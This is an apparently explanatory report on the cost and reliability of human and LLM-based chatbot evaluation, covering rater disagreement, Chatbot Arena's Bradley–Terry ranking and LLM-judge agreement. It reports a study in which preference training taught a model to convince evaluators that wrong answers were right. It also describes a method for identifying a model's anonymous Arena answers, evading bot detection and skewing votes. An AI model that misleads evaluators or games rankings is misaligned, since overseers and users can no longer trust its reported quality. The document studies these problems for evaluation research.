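### What raises the cost further?

Each additional quality that raters must judge makes a study longer and more tiring, according to Mehri and colleagues, so researchers often drop some qualities. There is no standard list of qualities or definitions. Different studies have used "fluency", "readability" and "grammaticality" for much the same thing, which makes it harder to reuse earlier ratings instead of paying for new ones.

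Trained experts usually agree with one another more than crowdworkers do, but they are harder to recruit. Judging some answers also requires subject knowledge, such as when a user asks what legal protection she would have after reporting her colleague. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, hiring lawyers for the 780 long comparisons would cost about $5,700 instead of $1,140. Experts' higher agreement may reduce the number of ratings needed, but probably not enough to offset paying them five times as much.

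Training annotators also takes time. For each labelling task, Finch and colleagues had annotators practise on three specially written conversations and explained their mistakes to them. Only those who made few errors on the third could continue. There were eight tasks, so an annotator who did them all practised on 24 conversations before producing any data. Finch and colleagues also planned to repeat the study with students and with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, but ran out of time.

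Researchers then have to check the work. Smith and colleagues first tested workers on four pairs of replies in which one reply was clearly better. They also discarded all ratings from anyone whose chat messages were very short, repetitive, in capitals or offensive. Deriu and colleagues report that the organisers of ConvAI2, an earlier chatbot competition, discarded half of their conversations with chatbots because of low quality. When Deriu and colleagues tested conversations from the competition's public round, crowdworkers took the human speakers for bots in 45% of cases.

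Excluding people who write offensive messages also removes the situations in which a chatbot most needs ethical judgement. To test a chatbot in these situations, people have to write and read abuse. In Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, for example, at least four people read each reply.

Reading abusive or problematic text can distress people, and protecting them adds work. Finch and colleagues warned that abusive replies could make their students uncomfortable, so they first tested the chatbots extensively by hand and among members of their laboratory. They also let workers leave the study at any time, and read all 400 conversations to check for sensitive personal information before publishing them. For ProsocialDialog, GPT-3 wrote the problematic remarks, but this only partly protected workers because they still had to read and answer them.

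### Raters who use language models

Crowdworkers paid a fixed sum per task earn more per hour if they work faster, and using a chatbot can speed up the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper. They trained a classifier to distinguish human summaries from ChatGPT's and applied it to the 46 summaries they received. It marked between 33% and 46% of them as machine-written, depending on the confidence threshold they set.

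Records of the workers' typing supported the result. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting, and the classifier marked none of these as machine-written, at least at the stricter setting. But 46 summaries is a small sample, and Veselovsky and colleagues chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a language model. The figure dates from June 2023 and is weak evidence of how many workers use chatbots for other tasks today.

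More recently, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed at least one case of a worker using a language model. The share was 60% among researchers with over five years' experience, which suggests that others may have missed it. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

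The most common signs of machine-written answers were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each reported by 28 of the 44 researchers. Neither is proof, since a person can write blandly or work fast. Most of the 44 had expected the problem and taken precautions, such as warnings, attention checks or blocking copy and paste. After detecting machine-written answers, 57% excluded them, while 14% included them without special treatment. Researchers who reject work on weak evidence may refuse to pay someone who did it honestly.

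Both studies concern written answers. Choosing between two chatbot replies is quicker than writing a summary, so workers have less to gain by delegating it to a language model, but researchers have no writing style to inspect for signs that they did. Smith and colleagues asked workers to explain each choice in a pairwise comparison, which gives researchers some text to check, although a chatbot can write the explanation too. If a worker does delegate the choice, the researcher pays a human wage for a language model's judgement and uses that judgement as the human standard.

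### When averaging several raters helps

Since one person's rating can be unreliable, researchers often average several. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, measured how much averaging helps when raters read conversations they took no part in. They asked 124 crowdworkers to rate 200 conversations about which film to watch. Workers imagined themselves as the person seeking a recommendation and rated 18 qualities from 1 to 5. After checks removed seven workers, each conversation had four to eight ratings per quality.

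Reliability here means the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the conversations, with the rest coming from differences between raters and from chance. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For accuracy, r was 0.30, so the average of about five raters reached 0.69. Müller and colleagues call values from 0.50 to 0.75 moderate and values above 0.75 good. The last column below gives the number of raters needed to reach 0.75, calculated with the formula.

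| Quality | One rater | Average of about five | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Trust | 0.26 | 0.64 | 9 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 | 17 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | 22 |

Five raters are enough to give a usable measure of whether a conversation was helpful, but not of how warm or human it seemed. Raters earned £3.75 for ten conversations, including a deliberately bad one to catch careless raters. At that rate, 200 conversations cost £75 with one rater each, £525 with seven and £1,650 with 22.

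Müller and colleagues also report that a simpler statistical model gave a reliability of zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. They attribute this to some raters being stricter than others. That explanation is doubtful, because their main model also counts differences in strictness as error, so the two models should give similar estimates. The zeros may instead come from a problem in fitting the simpler model. Krippendorff's alpha, which they calculated separately, was between 0.14 and 0.28 and supports the figures in the table.

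Workers who liked a conversation tended to rate it highly on many qualities at once, so the 18 ratings they were paid for overlapped. Ratings of satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system were especially closely related. Müller and colleagues recommend asking about fewer qualities and using more than one rater. Both speakers in these conversations were people, and they discussed films, so the numbers may differ for chatbots or for ethical advice.

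The formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent. Averaging reduces the effect of one rater's bad mood, but not the effect of an error that several raters share, for example because they asked the same chatbot which answer to choose.

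## Why do raters disagree, and does preference measure quality?

Averaging several ratings makes most sense when the raters are trying to measure the same thing. Raters may disagree because some are careless, because the instructions are unclear, or because they have different tastes or values. Researchers can discard careless ratings and rewrite unclear instructions, but if they discard sincere disagreement, they lose information about what some people think. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that major public preference datasets nonetheless keep one label per comparison, either from one annotator or from a consensus of several.

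### Careless raters

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item. The researchers looked for raters who often took less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time of two minutes per conversation, and for raters who gave every conversation the same label. They removed 19 raters.

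Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed these ratings together with ratings of 990 more conversations. They also treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as a warning sign. This test can flag an attentive person with an uncommon view, so they checked flagged raters' answers by hand before excluding anyone. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

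Raters disagree partly because they judge differently, not only because they are careless. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as the researchers collected more ratings, and noise alone could not explain it. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement came mainly from differences between annotators that were too stable to result from random clicking, such as how strict each one was.

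### Unclear instructions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, asked one group of annotators whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. They asked another group whether the post met the criteria for hate speech set out in detailed guidelines. The first group had 73.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.20, and the second had 93.7% and 0.78. A control group with little instruction had a kappa of only 0.15. ToxiChat's stance labels were similar to the first group's, with 85% raw agreement but an alpha of 0.22.

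The guidelines made the labels more reliable by getting everyone to apply the same definition of hate speech, but the labels are valid only if that definition is a good one. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful should ask raters for their own views and expect disagreement, while a company enforcing a policy should ask them to apply the policy's definition.

Detailed criteria don't always produce agreement. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), Zhao, Rush and Goyal recruited four committed computer science students to judge answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students compared answers from four pairs of models on thesis, organisation, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style. They had unlimited time and could ask for clarification. The resulting 20 kappa values ranged from about −0.12 to 0.27.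 Four students are a small sample, but carelessness is unlikely to explain their low agreement. Guidelines can define hate speech fairly precisely, but a good argument about education is much harder to define.

### Differences of taste

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people compared each pair of answers. MultiPref has four annotators per pair and HelpSteer2 has three to five. The researchers counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They read samples of the divided pairs and recorded the likely reasons for disagreement, sometimes several for one pair.

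| Likely reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not mistakes. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the reasons for disagreement from the answers being compared. Two answers usually differ in length or format, so a careless choice between them could look like a difference in taste.

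When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on majority labels, the models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. A chatbot trained with such a reward would learn to suit one group's taste even where people are split. Reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer were better at identifying pairs that raters disagreed on.

### Who finds a conversation unsafe?

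Raters' judgments of safety can vary with their backgrounds. In one DICES conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters who remained after the quality checks, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

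Homan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to ratings from 252 people across 1,340 conversations and found no clear effect of race or ethnicity alone. Combinations of race and gender mattered more. The model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call one safe. These estimates rest on small groups, with 24 Asian and 46 South Asian raters in total. Age also had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. The main text reports fewer safe ratings from older people, while a figure caption reports fewer unsafe ones.

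In 30% of the 350 conversations, Google's safety experts chose "unsafe" while most ordinary raters chose "safe". The reverse happened in 4%. The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so they may apply its policy more consistently, but this doesn't make them better judges of what will upset a particular group of users.

### What a majority vote hides

Suppose 80 people from group X and 20 from group Y rate two chatbot replies. The table shows how many call each reply unsafe.

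| | Group X (80 people) | Group Y (20 people) | Total | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 16 | 4 | 20 | Safe |
| Reply 2 | 4 | 16 | 20 | Safe |

Both replies get the same label with 80% agreement. But 20% of each group objects to the first reply, while 80% of group Y objects to the second. A developer who keeps only the majority label cannot see that the second reply is a serious problem for group Y.

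With small panels, the label can also depend on who is rating. If a researcher drew five raters at random from a large population divided in the same way as the White raters over the lynching conversation, a majority would call it unsafe about 25% of the time, compared with about 84% for a population divided in the same way as the Black raters. Recruiting more people from the same group would make the label more reliable but not more representative.

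*Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommends publishing how widely labels vary alongside the agreement score, and checking for systematic differences between groups. This shows a developer where raters disagree, but someone must still decide how to handle the disagreement. ProsocialDialog let a single vote mark a possible emergency. If a developer applied the same rule to every reply, one careless rater could veto any of them.

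### Preferences across countries

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models in late 2023. Participants wrote an opening message, scored answers from up to four models and continued the conversation with the one they scored highest. The researchers asked for some conversations about the participants' values and others about controversial subjects. In a survey beforehand, most participants agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, but they were divided on whether a chatbot should reflect their values.

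The models' ranking depended on who rated them and what they discussed. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral-7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, LLaMA-7B fell seven places in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four places in the United States. Zephyr-7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Some of the regional changes may be due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people gave unstable rankings.

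No model satisfied everyone. In the United States sample, participants choosing among four models picked the most popular one about 45% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting different groups choose one model for the whole country. When 100 White participants chose, the average result for the population was at least as good as when a representative sample of 100 chose, but the result for non-White participants was worse, which an average satisfaction score would not show.

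Style affected the scores too. People gave higher scores to longer answers, numbered lists and answers that ended with a question, and much lower scores to refusals. Together, the features Kirk and colleagues measured explained only 6% of the variation in scores. They had told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so length could matter more in ordinary use.

### Do people prefer accurate answers?

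Even when raters agree, they may be responding to something other than quality. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes experiments with answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Assertiveness affected how raters judged errors, so an answer could seem more accurate because it sounded confident. Raters also preferred the more assertive answers, and their overall preferences gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency.

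For example, one chatbot might tell a worker that the law requires her to report her colleague's false expense claims today, while another might say that her duty depends on her contract and local law. The first answer sounds more knowledgeable but could be wrong, so the second may help her more even if she finds it less satisfying. The same experiments gave preliminary evidence that preference training makes chatbots more assertive, which would strengthen the effect.

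Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that preference training can teach a model to persuade people when it is wrong. On a question-answering task and a programming task, they compared a learned reward of the kind developers normally use with a perfect check, which rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test.

Training with the learned reward led the model to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and convince them that wrong answers were right. Training with the perfect check made answers correct more often, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the model had learned to give correct answers but not to explain them well, so evaluators often said they were unsure. A higher approval score can therefore reflect better persuasion, and an improvement in accuracy may barely affect approval.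 There is no perfect check for advice about a colleague, so a developer would have more trouble noticing when approval and quality diverge.

### How Arena ranks chatbots

The best-known ranking based on human preference comes from Arena, a public website that opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor writes a message, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names.

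Arena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

Two models with equal scores each have an expected win rate of 50% against the other. A lead of 50 points raises the higher-scoring model's expected win rate to 1 / (1 + 10^(−50/400)), or about 57%. A program finds the scores that best fit all the recorded votes, so two models' scores can be compared even if raters have rarely judged those models against each other.

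The top models' scores are close together. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) reported the ranking for 9–15 November 2026 in *AI 大模型周榜*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,526 points, four more than Gemini 4 Argon. The formula gives Carbon a 50.6% win rate against Argon, and detecting a preference that small with 80% power would take about 59,000 direct comparisons. Carbon had 4,273 votes against all opponents, and its score had a margin of error of 10 points, so ITHome treated the two as tied. The model in 28th place had 1,482 points, so Carbon would beat it only about 56% of the time.

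The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's appeal. But PRISM's rankings changed with region and subject, so a model's Chatbot Arena score depends partly on who votes and what they ask. Kirk and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models did much worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena. They suggest the difference may come from PRISM's more controversial subjects, its more varied participants or their incentives.

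### How much do bad votes matter?

Suppose a model truly leads another by 50 points, and 10% of the votes between them are random. The stronger model wins 57.1% of the sincere votes and half of the random ones, so its overall win rate is 0.9 × 0.571 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 56.4%, which corresponds to a lead of 45 points. If that 10% all goes to the weaker model instead, the stronger one wins only 0.9 × 0.571 = 51.4%, and its measured lead falls to about 10 points.

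| Votes | Stronger model wins | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| All sincere | 57.1% | 50 points |
| 10% random | 56.4% | 45 points |
| 10% all for the weaker model | 51.4% | 10 points |
| 12.5% all for the weaker model | 50.0% | 0 points |

Zhao and colleagues tested both kinds of bad vote on 55,000 real Arena votes covering 64 models. When they replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, Llama-2-13b rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b stayed 21st. Random votes shrink the gaps between models but do not favour any of them, so the changes in rank were probably due to chance. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes, so their scores were uncertain.

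Arena's scores are now based on far more data. The Iranian news agency Mehr News, in *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, reported over 7.9 million votes on 394 models by 21 August 2026. Random votes should therefore affect the ranking of established models less, although new models still start with few votes.

Collecting more votes doesn't correct for a campaign to change a model's rank if the campaign's share of votes stays the same. When Zhao and colleagues gave 10% of votes to a chosen model, Mistral-7b rose from 36th to 29th place and Llama-2-7b from 21st to 17th. For a new model with 4,273 votes, 10% is about 430.

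Arena hides the models' names, so a developer who wanted to cheat would first need to recognise its own model's answers. Zhao and colleagues did this by checking how often the words in an answer were among those the model was likely to produce. The method recognised at least 91% of the target model's answers and wrongly flagged 10–13% of the others. They also bypassed Arena's bot detection and submitted 100 automated votes in October 2024, all of them ties to avoid distorting the ranking. An attack was therefore possible then, but nobody knows what share of Arena's votes is careless or dishonest.

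Careful voters can also change their standards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the period. In 14 pairs that met often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

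Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023. Chen and colleagues think that people came to expect more as chatbots improved. They controlled for language, subject and difficulty labels, but the records contained no messages or answers, so harder questions could still explain part of the change. They also identified voters by network address, which several people can share. Even so, an approval rate from 2023 may not mean the same as one from 2024, which is a reason to compare two chatbots directly.

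### The dispute over Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4o on LMArena with a version that differed from the public release. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reports that Meta later acknowledged optimising a chatbot specifically for the ranking. The unoptimised version did significantly worse. LMArena changed its policies after the incident. Voters may have judged the optimised version accurately, but readers of the ranking used its score to judge the public release.

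In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) argued that LMArena gave large developers an advantage. According to The Decoder, these developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions between January and March 2025, Google 10 and Amazon 7. Singh and colleagues also estimated that entering ten nearly identical versions could add about 100 points to a model's score. LMArena disputed the study's claims.

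Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result, because the highest score probably benefited from luck. But luck is unlikely to explain a 100-point gain if the scores are based on thousands of votes. With a margin of error of 10 points, the best of ten equally good versions would score about 8 points too high on average. A much larger gain would require scores based on few votes, or versions that voters really liked to different degrees. In the second case, private testing helps a developer find the style that voters prefer, which may or may not give better answers.

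Developers also receive data from their models' conversations on the site, including users' messages and votes. Models from Google and OpenAI accounted for 61.4% of this data. The researchers found that training a model on more Arena data improved its performance on Arena-style comparisons, even when the model did slightly worse on other tests. This is evidence that a developer can raise a model's ranking without improving it overall. They also warned that telling developers when testing begins, and under which alias, could make vote manipulation easier.

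Since August 2024, Arena has tried to reduce the effect of style by publishing scores that adjust for the length of answers and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. The method adds the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model and estimates their effect along with the scores. If a model wins 57% of votes against a rival but would win only 52% if their answers had the same length and formatting, its lead would fall from about 50 points to about 14.

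This correction covers only features that a program can count, so it leaves out confidence and flattery. Flattery matters because Arena's voters judge answers to their own messages, much like ChatGPT users who give a thumbs-up. The correction can also go too far. If a longer answer is better because it warns about retaliation and explains how to report safely, the correction may attribute part of that advantage to length.

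### Arena in 2026

Arena, then called LMArena, announced a valuation of $1.7 billion and reported more than 5 million monthly users in *LMArena Raises $150 Million to Build the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* (LMArena, 2026). It said it earned money by selling evaluations to AI developers. OpenAI, Google and xAI were among the companies using its evaluations, and its ranking includes models from such companies. These business ties don't show that payments affect the scores, but they give outside researchers more reason to ask for access to the votes and testing records.

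Mehr News reports that Arena publishes a range of possible ranks for each model as well as a single rank, so readers can see when two models are too close to separate. In 2026, Arena also added to its text and search rankings a measure of factual accuracy, which extracts claims from an answer and checks whether they are true. This could catch a false statement about the law on reporting fraud that a voter might miss because the answer sounds confident. But if the worker also asks whether it is fair to report her colleague without speaking to him first, an answer could be bad advice even if it contains no false claims.

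## How well do LLM judges agree with people?

LLM judges are much cheaper than people. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used language models to score about 17,800 emotional-support conversations for roughly $541 in model fees, or three cents each. At the $20 an hour that Finch and colleagues aimed to pay, one annotator's overall scores for a conversation cost about 93 cents. Researchers compare LLM judgments with human ones to find out whether LLMs can replace human judges.

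### How an LLM judge works

A developer sets up an LLM judge by writing a prompt. A short one might read:

> You will see a user's message and two answers, A and B. Decide which answer helps the user more. Consider whether each answer is accurate, addresses the question and gives sound advice. Ignore the order and length of the answers. Explain your choice in two or three sentences, then write "Verdict: A", "Verdict: B" or "Verdict: tie" on the last line.

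The message and the two answers follow. For the question about a colleague's expense claims, answer A might be "Stay out of it" and answer B might advise checking the facts and then reporting the matter. The model writes its explanation, and a program looks for the verdict on the last line.

A judge model's verdict can't be read if the model ignores the requested format. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Vicuna-13B, a small open model, gave unreadable verdicts in 22.5% to 78.8% of comparisons, depending on the prompt. GPT-4 always followed the format.

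A judge can also score one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 10. This takes fewer calls when a developer is comparing many chatbots, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift if the developer changes the judge model. With either method, the developer can add a reference answer to the prompt, which helps when the judge would otherwise copy a mistake from the answers it reads. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten math questions, showing it the answers to each question in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 cases with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when instructed to solve the problem first, and in 3 when the prompt included a solution it had produced separately.

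Many prompts include a rubric that lists and defines the qualities to score. Huang and colleagues' first rubric had nine qualities, including "advice restraint", or knowing when not to give advice. For each quality, the judge returned a whole number from 1 to 10 and a supporting quotation. Separate scores can show a difference that is not visible in the average. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on advice restraint, but only 0.32 lower on average across all nine qualities.

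Huang and colleagues also rewrote a rubric to score things a judge can count. The spread between strong judges' scores fell by 85%, while a weak judge's scores hardly changed. As with the hate-speech guidelines for human annotators, this makes the scores more reliable but not necessarily more valid.

### The result that started the practice

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues built in 2023, contains 80 questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and role-play, each with a follow-up question. Six models answered them. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted conflicting verdicts as ties. They also collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, most of them graduate students. The table shows how often two raters gave the same verdict on answers to the initial questions.

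| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong LLM judge agrees with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another. That figure comes from the first row, which leaves out more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. They put chance agreement at 33% because there are three possible verdicts. On that assumption, the second row gives a kappa of about 0.49 between GPT-4 and a person, and about 0.45 between two people.

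Agreement was also higher when the models differed more, rising from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had received no training as an assistant, so many of the choices were easy. Developers comparing successive versions of a model face harder choices.

When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's explanation. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have included something people had missed, or they may just have been persuasive. Most of the questions had no answer key to show which.

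Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on helpfulness and largely neglected safety and honesty. They also combined accuracy, relevance and creativity in one verdict. The 85% figure is therefore evidence about which answers people like, but not much evidence about whether GPT-4 can recognise bad ethical advice.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest recent test and covers models released between 2024 and March 2026. The researchers collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges made by nine developers. They measured how well the judges agreed with human or correct labels, how consistent each judge was when it repeated a task, and how position and length affected its judgements. All the judges used the same pairwise prompt, and the researchers turned off or limited the extended reasoning that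 some models do before answering.

The researchers used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench and 2,981 from RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which one answer has already been marked as better. RewardBench's standard set-up always shows the better answer first, so every correct label would be "A" and kappa would be zero however good the judge was. The researchers therefore shuffled the order.

The remaining 350 pairs came from JudgeBench (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether a judge can recognise a correct answer. Tan and colleagues argue that crowdworkers are a poor standard for difficult questions because they may choose the more plausible or longer answer, so they started with exam questions, logic puzzles, mathematics and programming tasks that have known solutions. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and they kept the questions it got right only some of the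 time. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so style is little help in identifying the correct one.

In the original test, a judge had to choose the correct answer without contradicting itself when the order of the two answers changed. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o did this for 50.9% of pairs. A judge that guessed separately in each order would be right both times in only 25% of pairs, though Tan and colleagues call GPT-4o's result no better than guessing. They also found that models judged answers about as well as they solved the problems. With a more detailed prompt, GPT-4o scored 56.6% as a judge and 54.6% as a solver.

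The table shows Norman and colleagues' results for eight of their judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
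| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 80.3% | 0.392 | 0.271 | 0.679 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.798 |

Across all 21 judges, kappa ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Its MT-Bench rank means little, because its raw agreement was within one percentage point of the top judge's. The difference between the two on JudgeBench is too large to be due to chance.

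Newer models are much better at recognising correct answers, but hardly any better at predicting people's preferences. On JudgeBench, kappa with the correct answers rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, the same models' kappa with people's preferences was 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457. One likely reason is that people disagree about MT-Bench answers. If two people have a kappa of about 0.45 with each other, even an excellent judge cannot always agree with both.

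### Why is kappa so much lower than raw agreement?

Gemini 3.1 Pro had 84.9% raw agreement on MT-Bench but a kappa of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement. They argue that when raters use A, B and "tie" about equally often, chance agreement is about a third, and 80–85% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. The formula gives a different answer:

(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

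With two evenly used labels, kappa would be 0.70. For 84.9% agreement to give a kappa of 0.51, chance agreement would have to be about 69%. With two labels, that would require the judge and the people to favor the same label, each using it about 81% of the time, but Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench labels as balanced. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, as the example in the first section showed, though Norman and colleagues write that they raise it.

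More likely, the two figures cover different comparisons. Norman and colleagues define raw agreement to exclude every comparison that people called a tie, but they list "tie" as one of MT-Bench's labels and do not mention removing those comparisons before calculating kappa.

Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of answers and choose A in 400, B in 400 and a tie in 200. An LLM judge never calls a tie, chooses A and B equally often, and agrees with people on 680 of the 800 pairs where they chose a winner.

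| | Human ties left out | Human ties included |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 800 | 1,000 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 68% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 40% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Comparing 85% from one column with 0.47 from the other gives a gap of 38 points, close to the average of 38.6 that Norman and colleagues found. In this example, correcting for chance accounts for 15 of those points and including ties accounts for the other 23. This explanation also fits the 2023 results, where GPT-4's agreement fell from 85% to 66% when Zheng and colleagues included ties. The explanation remains an inference until someone recalculates both figures from the same comparisons.

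The JudgeBench figures have a similar problem, even though human ties can't occur, because every pair has a correct answer. Gemini's 96.4% raw agreement and kappa of 0.841 imply chance agreement of 77%, while Claude Opus 4.6's 95.6% and 0.875 imply 65%. Two judges that are nearly always right on the same pairs should have almost the same chance agreement. Perhaps the raw figures leave out pairs that the judge called a tie. The problem affects which judge ranks first, because Gemini leads on raw agreement and Claude on kappa.

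Norman and colleagues are still right that 85% sounds better than it is. Which figure a developer should use depends on the decision. A developer who only wants to know which of two clearly different chatbots people prefer can leave out ties and use 0.70. Ties should be included when the question is whether a new version differs from the old one, because a judge that never recognises a tie will pick a winner even when the two are equally good.

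### Position and length

A judge's verdict should stay the same when the two answers switch order. Norman and colleagues counted how often it changed, and also calculated position bias, which is how far the share of wins for one position is from half. To test reliability, they gave 17 of the judges the same comparisons three to five times and calculated Krippendorff's alpha across the repeats.

| Judge | Alpha between repeats (MT-Bench) | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Verdict changes with order (MT-Bench) | Verdict changes with order (JudgeBench) |
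|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge when given the same comparison again, but it also had the strongest position bias. A judge that always chose the answer shown first would be perfectly consistent, regardless of the answers' content. A developer who tests a judge only by repeating the same prompt could therefore mistake a biased judge for a good one.

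The position-bias figures are harder to interpret than the percentages. If swapping the answers changes 18.9% of Qwen's verdicts, one position can win at most 59.5% of the time, which is a bias of 0.095 rather than the reported 0.192. Tie verdicts may account for the difference. A judge can also have a low bias but change its verdicts often, as GPT-4o-mini does, because changes towards the first answer cancel out changes towards the second.

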